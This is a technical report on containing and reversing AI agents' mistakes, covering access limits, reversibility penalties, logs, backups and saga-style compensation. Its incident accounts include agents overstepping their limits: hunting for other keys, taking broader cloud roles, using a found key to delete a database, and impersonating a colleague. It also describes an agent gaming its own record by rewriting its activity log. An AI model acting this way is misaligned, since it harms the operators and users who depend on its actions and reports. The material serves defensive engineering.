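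A cap on the number of actions does not prevent a single action from doing serious harm. If a system is allowed to send even one email, that email can leak an employee's contract.

### Narrow access rights

Access rights can stop even the first mistaken email. An agent that answers customers can't attach a staff contract if it has no access to staff files, regardless of what it decides or who is watching. PocketOS lost its database because a key it had created to manage web domains could also delete storage.

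Narrowing one key is not enough if an agent can find a broader one. In one incident Anthropic logged, an agent hit a login error and began searching settings files for other keys. Agents may also grant more access than they need to. In another case at the company, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full control of the cloud account. The classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the change.

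Users also widen access, because narrow permissions interrupt their work. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any code in a language such as Python, which in practice allows nearly everything.

Access rights also cannot separate a good use from a bad one when both need the same right. An agent that emails customers must be able to send email, so it can also send a wrong email. An operator can limit the recipients to addresses already in the customer records, or let one agent read private files and have a second agent that never sees them write to outsiders. But the shop's agent needed the same rights to refund the correct Ms Novak as it used when it refunded the wrong one.

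### Building reversibility into the agent's objective

Researchers have also tried to design agents that avoid irreversible actions on their own. Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number its designer assigns to results.

A designer could forbid every irreversible action, but that would rule out useful work. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare two agents. One crosses a room and can walk around a vase or through it. The other makes an omelette and has to break eggs. A good rule would protect the vase and allow the omelette, so they subtract a penalty from the reward:

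total reward = r − β × d

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the agent has disturbed the world, and β sets how much the disturbance counts. Smashing the vase saves only a few steps, so the penalty outweighs the gain, but breaking the eggs earns the whole reward for the omelette, which outweighs the penalty.

The simplest choice for d is 0 if the agent can still return to an earlier state, called the baseline, and 1 if it can't. Breaking one vase then costs as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead count how many states the agent can no longer reach:

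d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

N is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over every state s. In the simplest version, R(x, s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 if it can't. The result, called relative reachability, is the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can't reach now.

Take a room of three squares by three, with one box that the agent can push but not pull. The box can stand on any of nine squares and the agent on any of the other eight, which makes 72 states. The table shows how many the agent can reach with the box on each square:

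| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 8 | 24 | 8 |
| Centre | 24 | 72 | 24 |
| Bottom | 8 | 24 | 8 |

With the box in the middle of the room, the agent can push it anywhere. Once the box touches a wall, the agent can only slide it along that wall into one of two corners, so three positions remain, or 24 states. In a corner the box is stuck. If the box starts in the middle, the penalties are

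- box against a wall: (72 − 24)/72 ≈ 0.67
- box in a corner: (72 − 8)/72 ≈ 0.89

The simple measure gives 1 in both cases because the agent can't return the box to the middle from either place, so the agent has no reason to prefer the wall. In the researchers' test, in a larger room with a box, agents with the simple measure pushed the box into a corner, while agents with relative reachability took a slightly longer route to avoid that.

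The choice of baseline can create new problems. In one test, a dish of sushi moved along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. The agent compared the world with its starting state, in which nobody had eaten the sushi, so it took the dish off the belt to stop the person eating it. Changing the baseline to what would have happened without the agent fixed this problem but caused another. An agent that earned a reward for saving a vase from a belt then put it back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

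Krakovna and colleagues avoided both faults by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. But if an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash, so the formula does not penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car.

The exact method also works only in very small environments, because it needs to know whether the agent can get from each state to every other. A folder of 20 files, each either present or deleted, has 2^20 states, or about a million, and about a trillion pairs of states. The formula weights all states equally unless someone sets the weights by hand, so losing a shopping list would count as much as losing a patient's records.

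### Learning how to undo a task

An agent can also learn directly whether it could get back. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained simulated robots to do a task and to undo it. One program, the forward policy, attempts the task. A second, the reset policy, learns to return everything to the start. Before each action, the system checks

Q(s, a) > Q_min

where Q(s, a) is the reset policy's estimate of how well it could recover after taking action a in state s. If the reset policy earns 1 for getting back and 0 for failing, Q is its estimated chance of success. When the estimate is too low, the system cancels the action and the reset policy takes over.

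In a small grid with squares the agent could not leave, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 meant the agent would have needed 78% fewer rescues by a person, and it did not slow learning. A simulated arm that pushed a puck learned more slowly at first but reached the same reward with half as many rescues. A simulated runner near a cliff needed about a tenth as many rescues and ended with a higher reward, because it spent less time stuck at the bottom.

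A reset policy, which is trained to return a system to its starting state, learns which states it cannot escape partly by getting stuck in them. This does no harm in a simulation. An office agent could learn this way that an email to a stranger cannot be undone only by sending some, or by training in a realistic copy of the office. A reset policy that returned everything to the start would also erase any work done since.

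POLAR, a scoring system Kang and colleagues published in October 2026, needs no training because a person writes down beforehand how each tool's effects can be undone. Before each change, it looks for a sequence of undo steps and blocks the change if the sequence scores below 0.80.

Kang and colleagues tested it on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with six AI models as the agent and 150 attempts for each combination. POLAR improved the average result in eight of the 18 combinations. The table shows the two extremes, where 1 would mean that the agent did every task correctly:

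| Agent | Task | No gate | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, a weak model | Airline | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| | Retail | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| | Telecoms | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, the strongest overall | Airline | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| | Retail | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| | Telecoms | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Blocking changes probably helps weak agents because they make many wrong ones, while strong agents lose correct ones. The gains may not come from the search for an undo sequence. In a follow-up test on airline tasks, the researchers removed most of POLAR's knowledge of how to undo things, so it blocked almost every change. Agents improved by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. The scores measure completed tasks, and no one judged whether the blocked actions would have caused harm.

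### Where strict limits go wrong

A reversible action can still do serious harm. Suppose an agent locks a hospital's staff accounts by mistake and an administrator unlocks them ten minutes later. The accounts are restored, but a doctor may have needed a patient's allergy list in those ten minutes. An approval gate based only on reversibility would let the agent lock the accounts without asking. Waghmare and Sufi accept this and say that their scale does not replace a judgment of an action's severity. An operator should therefore require approval for any action that is either hard to undo or dangerous while it is in effect.

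Doing nothing can also cause irreversible harm. Suppose an agent monitors a pharmacy's vaccine freezer, which fails at 2 a.m., and the vaccines will spoil within the hour. If the agent has to wait until 8 a.m. for the manager to approve an emergency engineer who costs €400, the vaccines will be lost. Every approval request should therefore have a deadline and a stated outcome if nobody answers. For most irreversible actions that outcome should be refusal, but here the pharmacy could approve a budget for emergency repairs in advance.

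A trading firm that reaches its cap halfway through a hedge holds one side of it and can't buy the other, so its software should still accept orders that reduce its exposure.

Limits also cost useful work, as POLAR's results in retail show. The actions it blocked most often there were returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which are among the main things customers ask a shop to do. Whether a gate is worth its cost depends on how well it catches mistakes. Let p be the chance that an action is a mistake, q the chance that the reviewer catches it, L the loss if nobody does, and c the cost of asking. The gate pays for itself if

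p × q × L > c

Suppose one action in 1,000 is a mistake and each approval request costs €1 of a reviewer's time. If the reviewer catches 80% of mistakes, asking for approval is worthwhile when a mistake could lose more than €1,250. For a reviewer who catches 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the threshold is about €7,400.

The testers who had already seen 50 requests caught about 5%, which raises the figure to €20,000. Each unnecessary request therefore leaves the reviewer less attentive to the requests that matter, so adding an approval gate for a minor action may make the gate on a major one less safe.

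## Recording what a restoration will need

Some mistakes get past every gate and cap. Restoring the earlier state then depends on what the operator's systems saved before the agent acted, because a changed record seldom shows what it held before. Database designers solved this problem decades ago, and their method shows which details an agent's records need.

### How a database undoes work

A database keeps its data on disk in blocks called pages and works on copies of them in memory, which a crash wipes. For speed, it writes changed pages back to disk when convenient rather than each time a transaction commits. *Recovery*, a set of university course notes (DeLeonardis, 2023), explains that after a crash, the disk may therefore lack changes from finished transactions and may contain changes from unfinished ones.

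Write-ahead logging makes both faults repairable. The database writes a log entry with the old and new values to disk before it writes the changed page, which preserves the old value. It also writes all of a transaction's entries to disk before it treats the transaction as committed, which preserves the new values.

Suppose a shop's stock table has three rows, each on its own page, and two transactions are running. T1 records the sale of five lamps and commits. T2 changes the counts of chairs and desks, and the machine crashes before it commits. The log on disk reads:

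| Entry | Transaction | Row | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T1 | Lamps | 40 | 35 |
| 2 | T2 | Chairs | 25 | 30 |
| 3 | T1 | Commit | | |
| 4 | T2 | Desks | 10 | 5 |

Only the page with the chairs had reached the disk. The lamps are therefore wrong because a committed change is missing, and the chairs are wrong because an uncommitted one is there. The standard repair comes from Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, in *ARIES* (1992), and it has three phases:

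1. **Analysis.** The database reads the log and finds that T1 committed and T2 did not.
2. **Redo.** It repeats every logged change that the disk lacks, including T2's.
3. **Undo.** It goes backwards through T2's entries and writes back the old values, desks first and then chairs.

| Row | Before | On disk after the crash | After redo | After undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps | 40 | 40 | 35 | 35 |
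| Chairs | 25 | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| Desks | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

The system changes the desks to 5, even though it will change them back, because this returns the database to its exact state at the crash. It can then abort T2 like any other transaction.

Each page stores the number of the last log entry that changed it, so redo skips the chair update, which the page already includes. This matters when the log records an operation such as "add 5" instead of a value, because adding 5 twice would give 35 chairs.

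The database also logs each step of the undo, so if the machine crashes again halfway through, recovery continues from there. An operator reversing an agent's mistakes needs to log each step too, because someone else may have to take over the job.

If the disk itself fails, rebuilding the data takes an older full copy and every log entry made since. In Mohan and colleagues' method, the operator can discard old entries only after newer copies have made them unnecessary.

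### What an agent's log must add

A database controls every value it changes, but an agent also acts on systems that other companies run, often on instructions that came through another agent. Its log therefore has to show who acted, for whom, and what happened in those outside systems.

Many logs record too little for anyone to reconstruct what an agent did, even if they have an entry for every action. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data that came back.

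The shop's €80 refund to the wrong Ms Novak could have an entry like this:

| Field | Entry | Use in recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Returns agent, second copy | Find its other refunds |
| Task | Refund Ms Novak for order 3051 | Show who should have received the money |
| Approval | Owner, 10:02, with the text the owner saw | Show whether the owner could have spotted the mistake |
| Call | Refund tool, €80, account ending 4417 | Show who did receive it |
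| Request identifier | R-5502, the same on every retry | Prevent a second refund |
| Result | Accepted, payment reference 88231 | Trace the payment with the payment company |
| Earlier state | None saved | Warn that nobody can simply write it back |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends similar fields, along with the rule that allowed the call and the chain of agents that passed the task on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends that developers log the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. A log of the reasoning may help someone find the cause of a mistake, but restoration depends on the call's arguments and results and the earlier state.

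Some of these details are available only when the agent acts, such as the confirmation reference that a later cancellation needs. *Always-On Agents* argues more generally that a system that doesn't record how to undo an action when it acts can't implement rollback later.

The identifier for an outside effect has to exist even earlier, before the agent sends the request. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the action:

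identifier = hash(agent, type of action, contents, time period)

A hash function always turns the same input into the same short code, so a retry carries the same identifier as the first request. But if the input includes the hour, a request at 10:59 and its retry at 11:01 get different identifiers. Two genuine €80 refunds to one customer within the same hour would get the same identifier, so the customer would never receive the second. It is safer for the software to assign a random identifier when it logs the intended action and reuse it for every retry.

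If a service doesn't accept identifiers, the agent has to look up whether its first request worked before it tries again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) proves a limit on this method. Suppose a lookup can be up to one minute out of date, and the agent always completes a lost payment within ten minutes. If the first payment is slow and takes effect more than eleven minutes later, the agent will always pay twice, because until then it can't tell a slow payment from a lost one. The log should keep both payments even if the agent later refunds one, since the customer was without the money in the meantime.

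An agent that can edit its log can hide a mistake, as one of the agents in the AISI tests did when it rewrote its public activity. *Authorization Architectures* recommends storage that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. It also recommends that each entry contain the hash of the one before it, so that anyone who alters an old entry has to rewrite all the later ones.

A complete log is attractive to thieves because it can hold customers' data and access tokens. Operators can redact sensitive fields, but then nobody can restore the old values from the log. The log can instead refer to a saved copy that is stored more securely. Waghmare and Sufi require the audit record to include such a reference whenever an action counts as restorable because a copy was saved.

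### What a snapshot has to contain

A log can prove that an agent deleted a file at 10:04 without recording what the file contained. Restoring the file requires a snapshot.

Software can easily save too little to undo a change. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that change their own settings and tools. If an agent raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, the new state contains only the 60, so the software has to save the 30 first. It also has to save whether the setting existed before the change, because undoing the creation of a setting means deleting it. For a list whose order matters, it has to save the items' positions too.

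The researchers gave a model 600 tasks that each required such a change and a way to undo it. In 197 cases the change worked but the undo did not, and asking the model to repair its undo steps fixed none of them. The main obstacle was that the software could save and restore only a few kinds of setting, and retrying could not recover state that the software had no means to save. Even a program with access to the full earlier states found a working undo for only 48 of the 197 cases. When the researchers added ways to save files, network connections and ordered lists, the program found one for 191. The tasks ran in a simulated environment, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

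Snapshots of an agent's files have similar gaps:

- Commands can bypass the log of changes. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent whose undo log covers only its own file tools. A script that the agent runs could delete files without leaving an entry, so OpenDev also saves the project's files in a hidden version history at every step that changes them.
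- Some parts of a folder may be missing. The snapshots in *AgentRewind* (2026) leave out empty folders and most file permissions. If the whole workspace is a Git repository, they also leave out its history, so a rewind restores the files but keeps the agent's recorded versions.
- Outside effects are missing altogether. AgentRewind cannot take back a network request or a call to another company's service.

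Restoring only some of the state can make it inconsistent with the rest. If an agent creates a file and adds a matching row to a remote database, restoring only the folder deletes the file but leaves the row that refers to it. *Planarian* (2026) therefore takes snapshots of local and remote state together and restores both. It does not roll back the agent's context, so the agent still has a record of which attempt failed.

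In some file systems, restoring a snapshot also destroys evidence, because it discards everything that came after the snapshot, including the traces of what went wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a file system that keeps the abandoned versions and lets the agent return to them. That helps when the restoration is itself the mistake, as when Knight Capital's engineers removed the working code from seven servers.

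### When people have kept working

A perfect snapshot can still do damage if people have changed things since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this in November 2026, in the file experiment that showed a saved copy erasing another person's paragraph. The full experiment compared three ways to recover in each of three situations:

| After the agent's edit | Write back the whole saved copy | Write it back only if the file is unchanged | Three-way merge |
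|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edited the file | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Erased their edit | Left the file alone | Removed the agent's edit and kept theirs |
| Someone edited the same line | Erased their edit | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |

The researchers ran every combination on four variants of the file and got the same result each time. Restoring the whole saved copy therefore erased later work in all eight cases where there was any. A test that only checked whether the file matched the saved copy would have counted those eight as successes.

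The merge needs both the saved copy and the agent's version. Someone with only the saved copy can see that the current file differs from it, but can't tell which differences came from the agent. An agent's log should therefore keep both the old and the new text, as a database log does.

For numbers, recording the operation can be better than recording the old value. Suppose an agent wrongly adds 50 to a stock count of 100, and a colleague then records a sale of 10. The count is now 140. Restoring the old value of 100 would erase the sale, while subtracting 50 gives the correct count of 90. Mohan and colleagues describe logs of this kind, which let several transactions change the same number at once.

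### Git and SQLite

Waghmare and Sufi also tried to undo actions in Git and SQLite. Several ordinary undo steps worked only under certain conditions:

| Agent's action | Undo | When it worked | When it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record a new version in Git | Step back one version | Nobody had added a version since | It lost the markers of an unfinished merge, or removed a colleague's later version and kept the agent's |
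| Clear Git's list of staged changes | Add the file to the list again | The whole file had been on the list | It added too much if the list had held only some of the file's changes |
| Create a table in SQLite | Delete the table | The table was plain and still empty | It left an internal table behind, or erased a row that someone had added since |

The first failure in Git contradicts the researchers' own registry, which lists recording a version as restorable.

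The colleague's version disappeared because "step back one version" undoes whatever version is newest when the command runs. If the log records the identifier of the agent's version, the software can check that this version is still the newest before undoing it. A check like this stopped the undo and kept the colleague's work.

A similar check works for a single value in a database. Suppose an agent changed a price from €40 to €45. The undo can be a command that carries its own condition:

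set price = 40 where product = 7 and price = 45

If a colleague has since changed the price to €50, the condition matches nothing, the €50 stays, and someone has to decide which price is right. In the experiment, this kind of undo restored the old value whenever the row was unchanged, left the row alone if someone had changed it, and kept later edits to other rows.

These results show that the failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers chose situations likely to expose a weak undo and ran each on two small text samples. A second run gave identical results, as expected, because it used the same commands on the same data.

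The experiments also made changes one at a time. In an office, a colleague might save a file just after the software checks that it is unchanged but before the software restores the old copy, and the colleague's edit would be lost. The database command above largely avoids this because it checks and changes the data in a single step, but many file tools have no equivalent. The researchers also did not test crashes during recovery or expired copies.

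### Drafts in three browsers

An agent that tidies up after a task may close a browser tab containing a form that someone has partly filled in. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into test pages in Chromium (the open-source basis of Chrome), Firefox and Safari, closed the tabs and tried to get the text back.

| How the page kept the draft | Open the address again, any browser | Reopen the closed tab, Chromium or Firefox | Reopen the closed tab, Safari |
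|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Lost | Recovered | Lost |
| In storage tied to the tab | Lost | Recovered | Lost |
| On the computer, after every change | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered |
| On the computer, after the first edit only | First edit only | Recovered | First edit only |
| Not at all, in a formatted-text editor | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Someone who retypes a page's address may think a draft is gone when reopening the tab would bring it back. After a restart of Chromium or Firefox, only text that the page had saved on the computer came back, and with a new browser profile nothing did.

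Safari's poorer results may not be due to the browser itself, because the researchers operated it through its ordinary menus but controlled the other two browsers with automation software. The test pages also never sent drafts to a server, although many real sites do.

On this evidence, an operator can't reliably assign "close a tab" a single level of reversibility. It is safer to have the agent copy any unsent text to a file before closing a tab, or leave alone any tabs it didn't open.

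### Missing backups

In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the finished edit of the second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, a few weeks before its 22 November premiere. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the edit from the production company's server (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). TV4 investigated and blamed human error, saying no AI was involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*).

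Whoever deleted the files, the production company's backup didn't work. The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the series again, but they could not recover their earlier edits from it. The loss was limited to the editors' time, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027.

In another case the backups worked but disappeared with the original. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs online courses, tells the story under the name alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026). He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud services and keeps a "state file" listing the ones it manages. The accident took three steps:

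1. Grigorev had a new laptop and had left the state file on the old one. Terraform found no list, assumed that nothing existed and began to create duplicates of his services.
2. He stopped it, asked the agent to delete the duplicates, and copied the old file across.
3. The agent loaded the old file, which listed the live course platform, and told Terraform to destroy everything on the list.

That deleted a database with two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic snapshots. Grigorev paid for faster support from Amazon's AWS, whose staff found a snapshot he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Fortune (2026) also reports that AWS helped him recover the data. As at PocketOS, recovery depended on a copy the customer hadn't known about.

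The agent mistakenly relied on a record that was accurate but covered the wrong things. A list of live services is dangerous if software can load it in place of a list of temporary ones.

In July, an agent mistook a live database for a test one and ran a tool that emptied all 22 tables, then rebuilt the database from a saved description of its structure, Antipov reports. The description was out of date and left out two of the tables, so those were lost entirely. The developer recovered most of the contents from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild parts of the site. A copy of the data therefore needs to be stored with a current copy of its structure.

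### Keeping copies that work

A copy protects against an agent's mistake only if the same mistake can't destroy it. Suppose the original and the backup each have a 1 in 50 chance of being lost in a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing both is

1/50 × 1/50 = 1/2,500

If one command can delete both the original and its backups, the chance of losing everything is at least the chance that someone runs that command, however many backups there are. At least one copy should therefore be in a separate account that the agent has no credentials for, and out of reach of any tool that the agent uses to delete the original. Grigorev now keeps copies that Terraform doesn't manage. A folder that mirrors another is not enough, because it mirrors deletions too. According to Tom's Hardware, the law professor whose notes an agent deleted recovered them through Dropbox, because the service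 still had the earlier files.

Like a delay before a deletion, copies have to outlast the time it takes to notice a mistake and restore the data. Damage that nobody sees for two months will be in every copy from those two months, so a week of daily backups won't help. But old copies don't need to be as close together as recent ones. An operator could keep hourly copies for two days, daily ones for 30 days and monthly ones for a year:

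48 + 30 + 12 = 90 copies

Hourly copies for the whole year would come to 8,760. Personal data may need a shorter limit, as with soft deletes.

Changes made between copies also need to be recorded. If a nightly copy runs at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes the database at 11 p.m., the copy lacks 21 hours of work. A log of changes, stored separately, lets the operator restore the 2 a.m. copy and replay the changes up to the minute before the deletion. The log has to go back at least as far as the copy it will be used with.

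As with delayed deletions, only an account that the agent can't use should be able to delete copies or shorten how long they are kept. Grigorev switched on deletion protection, but notes that anyone with the right access can switch it off from the command line. Ideally, deleting a backup early should also require a second person.

Only a rehearsal shows whether a copy can be restored. Grigorev automated his:

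1. The cloud service makes its usual backup at 2 a.m.
2. At about 3 a.m. a program creates a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes.
3. A second program counts the rows in one table.
4. If that works, the program stops the new database but keeps it as a spare, and deletes the previous day's.

If a backup system breaks at a random moment, a daily test finds the fault after half a day on average, and a test every 90 days finds it after 45 days. Counting rows is a weak test because a table can have the right number of rows but the wrong contents. A better test writes a known record before each backup and looks for it afterwards, and also compares totals such as the sum of all payments.

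People should also rehearse the whole procedure occasionally, using only the accounts and keys they would have in an emergency. They should time it and include a case where colleagues have added work since the copy was made, which the automatic test never covers. The rehearsal should restore to a separate, clearly labelled place. At the end of his own recovery, Grigorev had both the restored database and an empty one he had made while waiting, and he had to take care to delete the right one.

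## Carrying out a reversal across several systems

A backup restores one system. An agent that spends an afternoon arranging travel or answering customers changes several, and each belongs to an operator who sees only part of the task. Someone outside those systems has to run the reversal, in an order that does no further damage:

1. Stop the agent, along with any copies of it, any agents it has started, and any messages or payments still waiting to go out.
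2. Withdraw its access.
3. List everything it changed.
4. Reverse those changes, newest first.
5. Check the result in each system.
6. Tell the people affected.

The operator should stop the agent before looking for the cause. Knight Capital's engineers looked for the cause first, and their code rollback spread the fault while the program was still trading. The operator should also keep the agent's log and context, because the list of changes comes largely from them.

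A scheduler may restart a stopped agent, and another copy may still have a working key. The agent at PocketOS used a key it found in an unrelated file to delete a database, so operators have to cancel every key an agent could read. But the reversal needs access to the same accounts. If the clean-up program uses the agent's key, cancelling that key disables the clean-up too. Operators therefore need to set up a recovery account beforehand that the agent has never been able to use.

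The changes that need reversing can be hard to spot in a long record. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and waited for an answer until the run ended. Of the 98 actions it took in 22 minutes, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. Nobody changed the name back, and someone who read only the last 81 turns would just see an agent waiting for a reply.

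The agent's log may be incomplete, so the operator should compare it with the records of outside services, such as the payment company's list of refunds. The operator's own list of actions should mark any request that never got an answer as "unknown". It should also include correct actions, with a note to leave them alone.

The order of reversal matters when one change builds on another. Suppose an agent raised a price from €40 to €45 and later to €50, and the log recorded the old values, €40 and €45. Restoring the newest entry first returns the price to €45 and then to the original €40, while starting with the oldest leaves it at €45. If two changes are independent, the operator can start with the one that has the nearest deadline, such as a hotel booking whose free cancellation ends at 6 p.m. Checking before each step for work other people have done since keeps the reversal from erasing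 it.

An undo request that returns "success" shows only that a service accepted it. A bank may accept a payment reversal on Monday and report on Wednesday that the recipient's account was empty. The operator should check the balance, booking or file directly, and keep the case open until the slower systems have returned a final result.

The people affected need to know what happened, what the operator has already reversed, and what they should do themselves. If they can limit the harm, for instance by changing a password, the operator should tell them as soon as the agent has stopped.

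### Sagas

In the 1980s, database researchers worked out how to organise the fourth step, the reversal. Database locks work well for a transaction that takes a few milliseconds, but if a travel booking waits a day for a manager's approval, locking the seats and rooms that long would hold up everyone else.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a task into a sequence of smaller transactions, each of which commits separately, so that other people's transactions can run in between. They called a task that can be split in this way a saga. The database guarantees that either all the steps complete or compensating transactions run to amend the part that was done. Call the steps T₁, T₂ and so on, and their compensations C₁, C₂ and so on. If the fourth step fails, the system runs

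T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

In Gray's 1981 example, a travel agent cancels bookings one by one. In a saga, the database system runs the compensations instead, so a program that crashes halfway doesn't leave the task half done.

The disadvantage is that everyone can see the results of each step before the saga has finished. If a saga books the last room in a hotel and cancels it an hour later, the room is free again, but a traveller who found the hotel full in that hour has probably booked somewhere else.

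### A trip that falls through

Suppose an agent books a business trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. After completing five steps, it finds that the return flight is sold out.

| Step | Price | Compensation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flight to Berlin | $900 | Cancel for a fee | $200 |
| 2. Berlin hotel, four nights | $600 | Cancel free of charge | $0 |
| 3. Email to a client, fixing lunch on Thursday | – | Write again to call it off | The client's time |
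| 4. Train to Cologne | $60 | Cancel for a fee | $20 |
| 5. Cologne hotel, two nights | $300 | Cancel and pay for one night | $150 |
| 6. Return flight | Sold out | None needed | – |

The agent cancels the Cologne hotel and then the train, writes to the client, and cancels the Berlin hotel and the outbound flight. It recovers $1,490 of the $1,860 it spent, so the reversal costs $370 even though every compensation worked.

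The table gives no price for undoing the email because nobody can unsend it. A second email can correct the client's belief that lunch is on, but if she moved another meeting to make room, that meeting stays moved and the agent's log has no record of it. Only she knows about it, so the second email should ask whether the change has caused her any trouble as well as announce it.

The agent should look for an alternative before it cancels anything. A return flight a day later, with another night in a hotel, might add $250 to the cost of the trip. That is $120 less than cancelling everything would cost, and the traveller still gets to Berlin.

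Booking in a different order would have avoided most of the loss. If the agent had started with the Berlin hotel, which it could cancel for free, and then tried the return flight, it would have found the problem after one booking and lost no money. Steps that are likely to fail or cheap to cancel should come early, and steps that nobody can undo should come last. The email could have waited until every booking was confirmed.

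### When a compensation fails

A compensation is itself a request to an outside service, so it can fail like any other. Suppose each of the five in the example succeeds 98% of the time, and that failures are independent. The chance that all five succeed is

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

About one in ten reversals would be incomplete. For a task with 35 compensations, the chance of a complete reversal would be less than half.

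Retrying helps a great deal if the failures are temporary. With one retry each, a compensation fails only if both attempts do, and the chance that all five succeed rises to

(1 − 0.02²)⁵ ≈ 0.998

But a retry won't help if a cancellation deadline has passed. If half of the failures are permanent, one retry raises the chance that all five compensations succeed to only about 95%. Several compensations can also fail for the same reason. If the recovery account has expired, none of them will work, so the calculation above is too optimistic for that case.

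Every compensation also needs its own request identifier, so that a retry can't refund a customer twice. When retries run out, a person has to take over and needs to know which compensations finished. In the meantime, the software should normally continue with compensations that don't depend on the failed one. For example, if the train cancellation fails, it should still cancel the hotel.

### Software that runs the reversal

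Three research systems apply these ideas to AI agents. They differ in how much of the reversal they leave to a language model.

In *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), models draft a travel plan, the user approves it, and the system carries it out as a saga with a compensation for each booking. The system logs the inputs, results and reasoning of every step, and records which steps depend on which others. After a failure, it uses those dependencies to decide what to cancel and replans only the affected part of the trip. Separate models, each with a short context, check the work.

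Chang and Geng keep the log because models lose track of what has already happened. In one test, a driver called Pat had to collect two friends from an airport before a wedding. At 1 p.m. an accident tripled travel times to and from the airport, and the researchers asked several models for a new plan. DeepSeek R1's plan had Pat leave for the airport at 1:05, although Pat had already arrived there at 12:40 under the original schedule. Claude 3.7's plan kept the old driving times. A model that plans a reversal from its own context could similarly try to cancel a booking that doesn't exist or overlook one that does.

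These tests give little evidence of how well SagaLLM reverses anything. They used four planning puzzles with no real bookings. Chang and Geng print the other models' faulty schedules but don't count how many reversals their own system completed. In their summary, they rate their system with words such as "always" and "systematic".

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, give the model much less to do. STRATUS repairs failures in cloud services, such as a wrong setting that stops part of a website from working. Its agents detect the failure, diagnose it and try a repair, and a separate undo agent takes back repairs that don't help. The system measures how bad things are with a weighted sum:

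severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × failed machines

Each repair is a group of at most 20 commands. The system records the state beforehand, runs the commands and compares the severity before and after. If the severity has risen or the service has crashed completely, the undo agent reverses the commands. Otherwise the repair stays. In one example, an upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11. The upgrade stays because only the end result counts. A faulty upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

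The undo agent is a simple program that reverses recorded changes, starting with the most recent. The researchers call it "arguably not intelligent", which is an advantage because a program that only follows a list can't add steps of its own. This works only if every command has an undo, so STRATUS refuses commands that lack one or replaces them. For example, when an agent asks to delete a file, STRATUS moves it to a backup volume instead.

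Chen and colleagues also tested how much the undo contributed. On 13 repair problems, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, they compared three versions:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Retries, without undoing failed attempts | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Retries, each after a full undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

Retrying hardly helped unless the system first undid the failed attempt, probably because each failed repair left the service in a worse state for the next one. Undoing failed attempts therefore made the agent more effective as well as safer.

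The sample is small, and the result on a second set of problems is weaker than it looks. STRATUS solved 9 of the 18, but in eight problems it relied on the simulated faults disappearing when it restarted the affected programs. A real hardware defect or wrong setting would still be there after a restart.

Undoing changes is also easier for STRATUS than for the travel agent. Cloud platforms keep a description of the state each service should be in, so restoring an old description restores the service without involving a hotel or airline. STRATUS allows only one of its own agents to make changes at a time, but it cannot coordinate with an engineer who edits the same setting, so an undo could erase that engineer's work. Chen and colleagues accept that a change affecting outside parties cannot be perfectly undone.

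The third system, Robust Agent Compensation, which section one introduced for its pairs of booking and cancelling tools, is meant for agents that decide their next step as they go. A programmer adds it to an existing agent without changing the agent's code. It logs every tool call. When a call fails, it works through three responses:

1. It retries, with a pause between attempts, if the fault looks temporary.
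2. It asks a model for another tool that could do the same job.
3. If neither works, it compensates every completed call in the log, so that each step goes before the steps it depended on.

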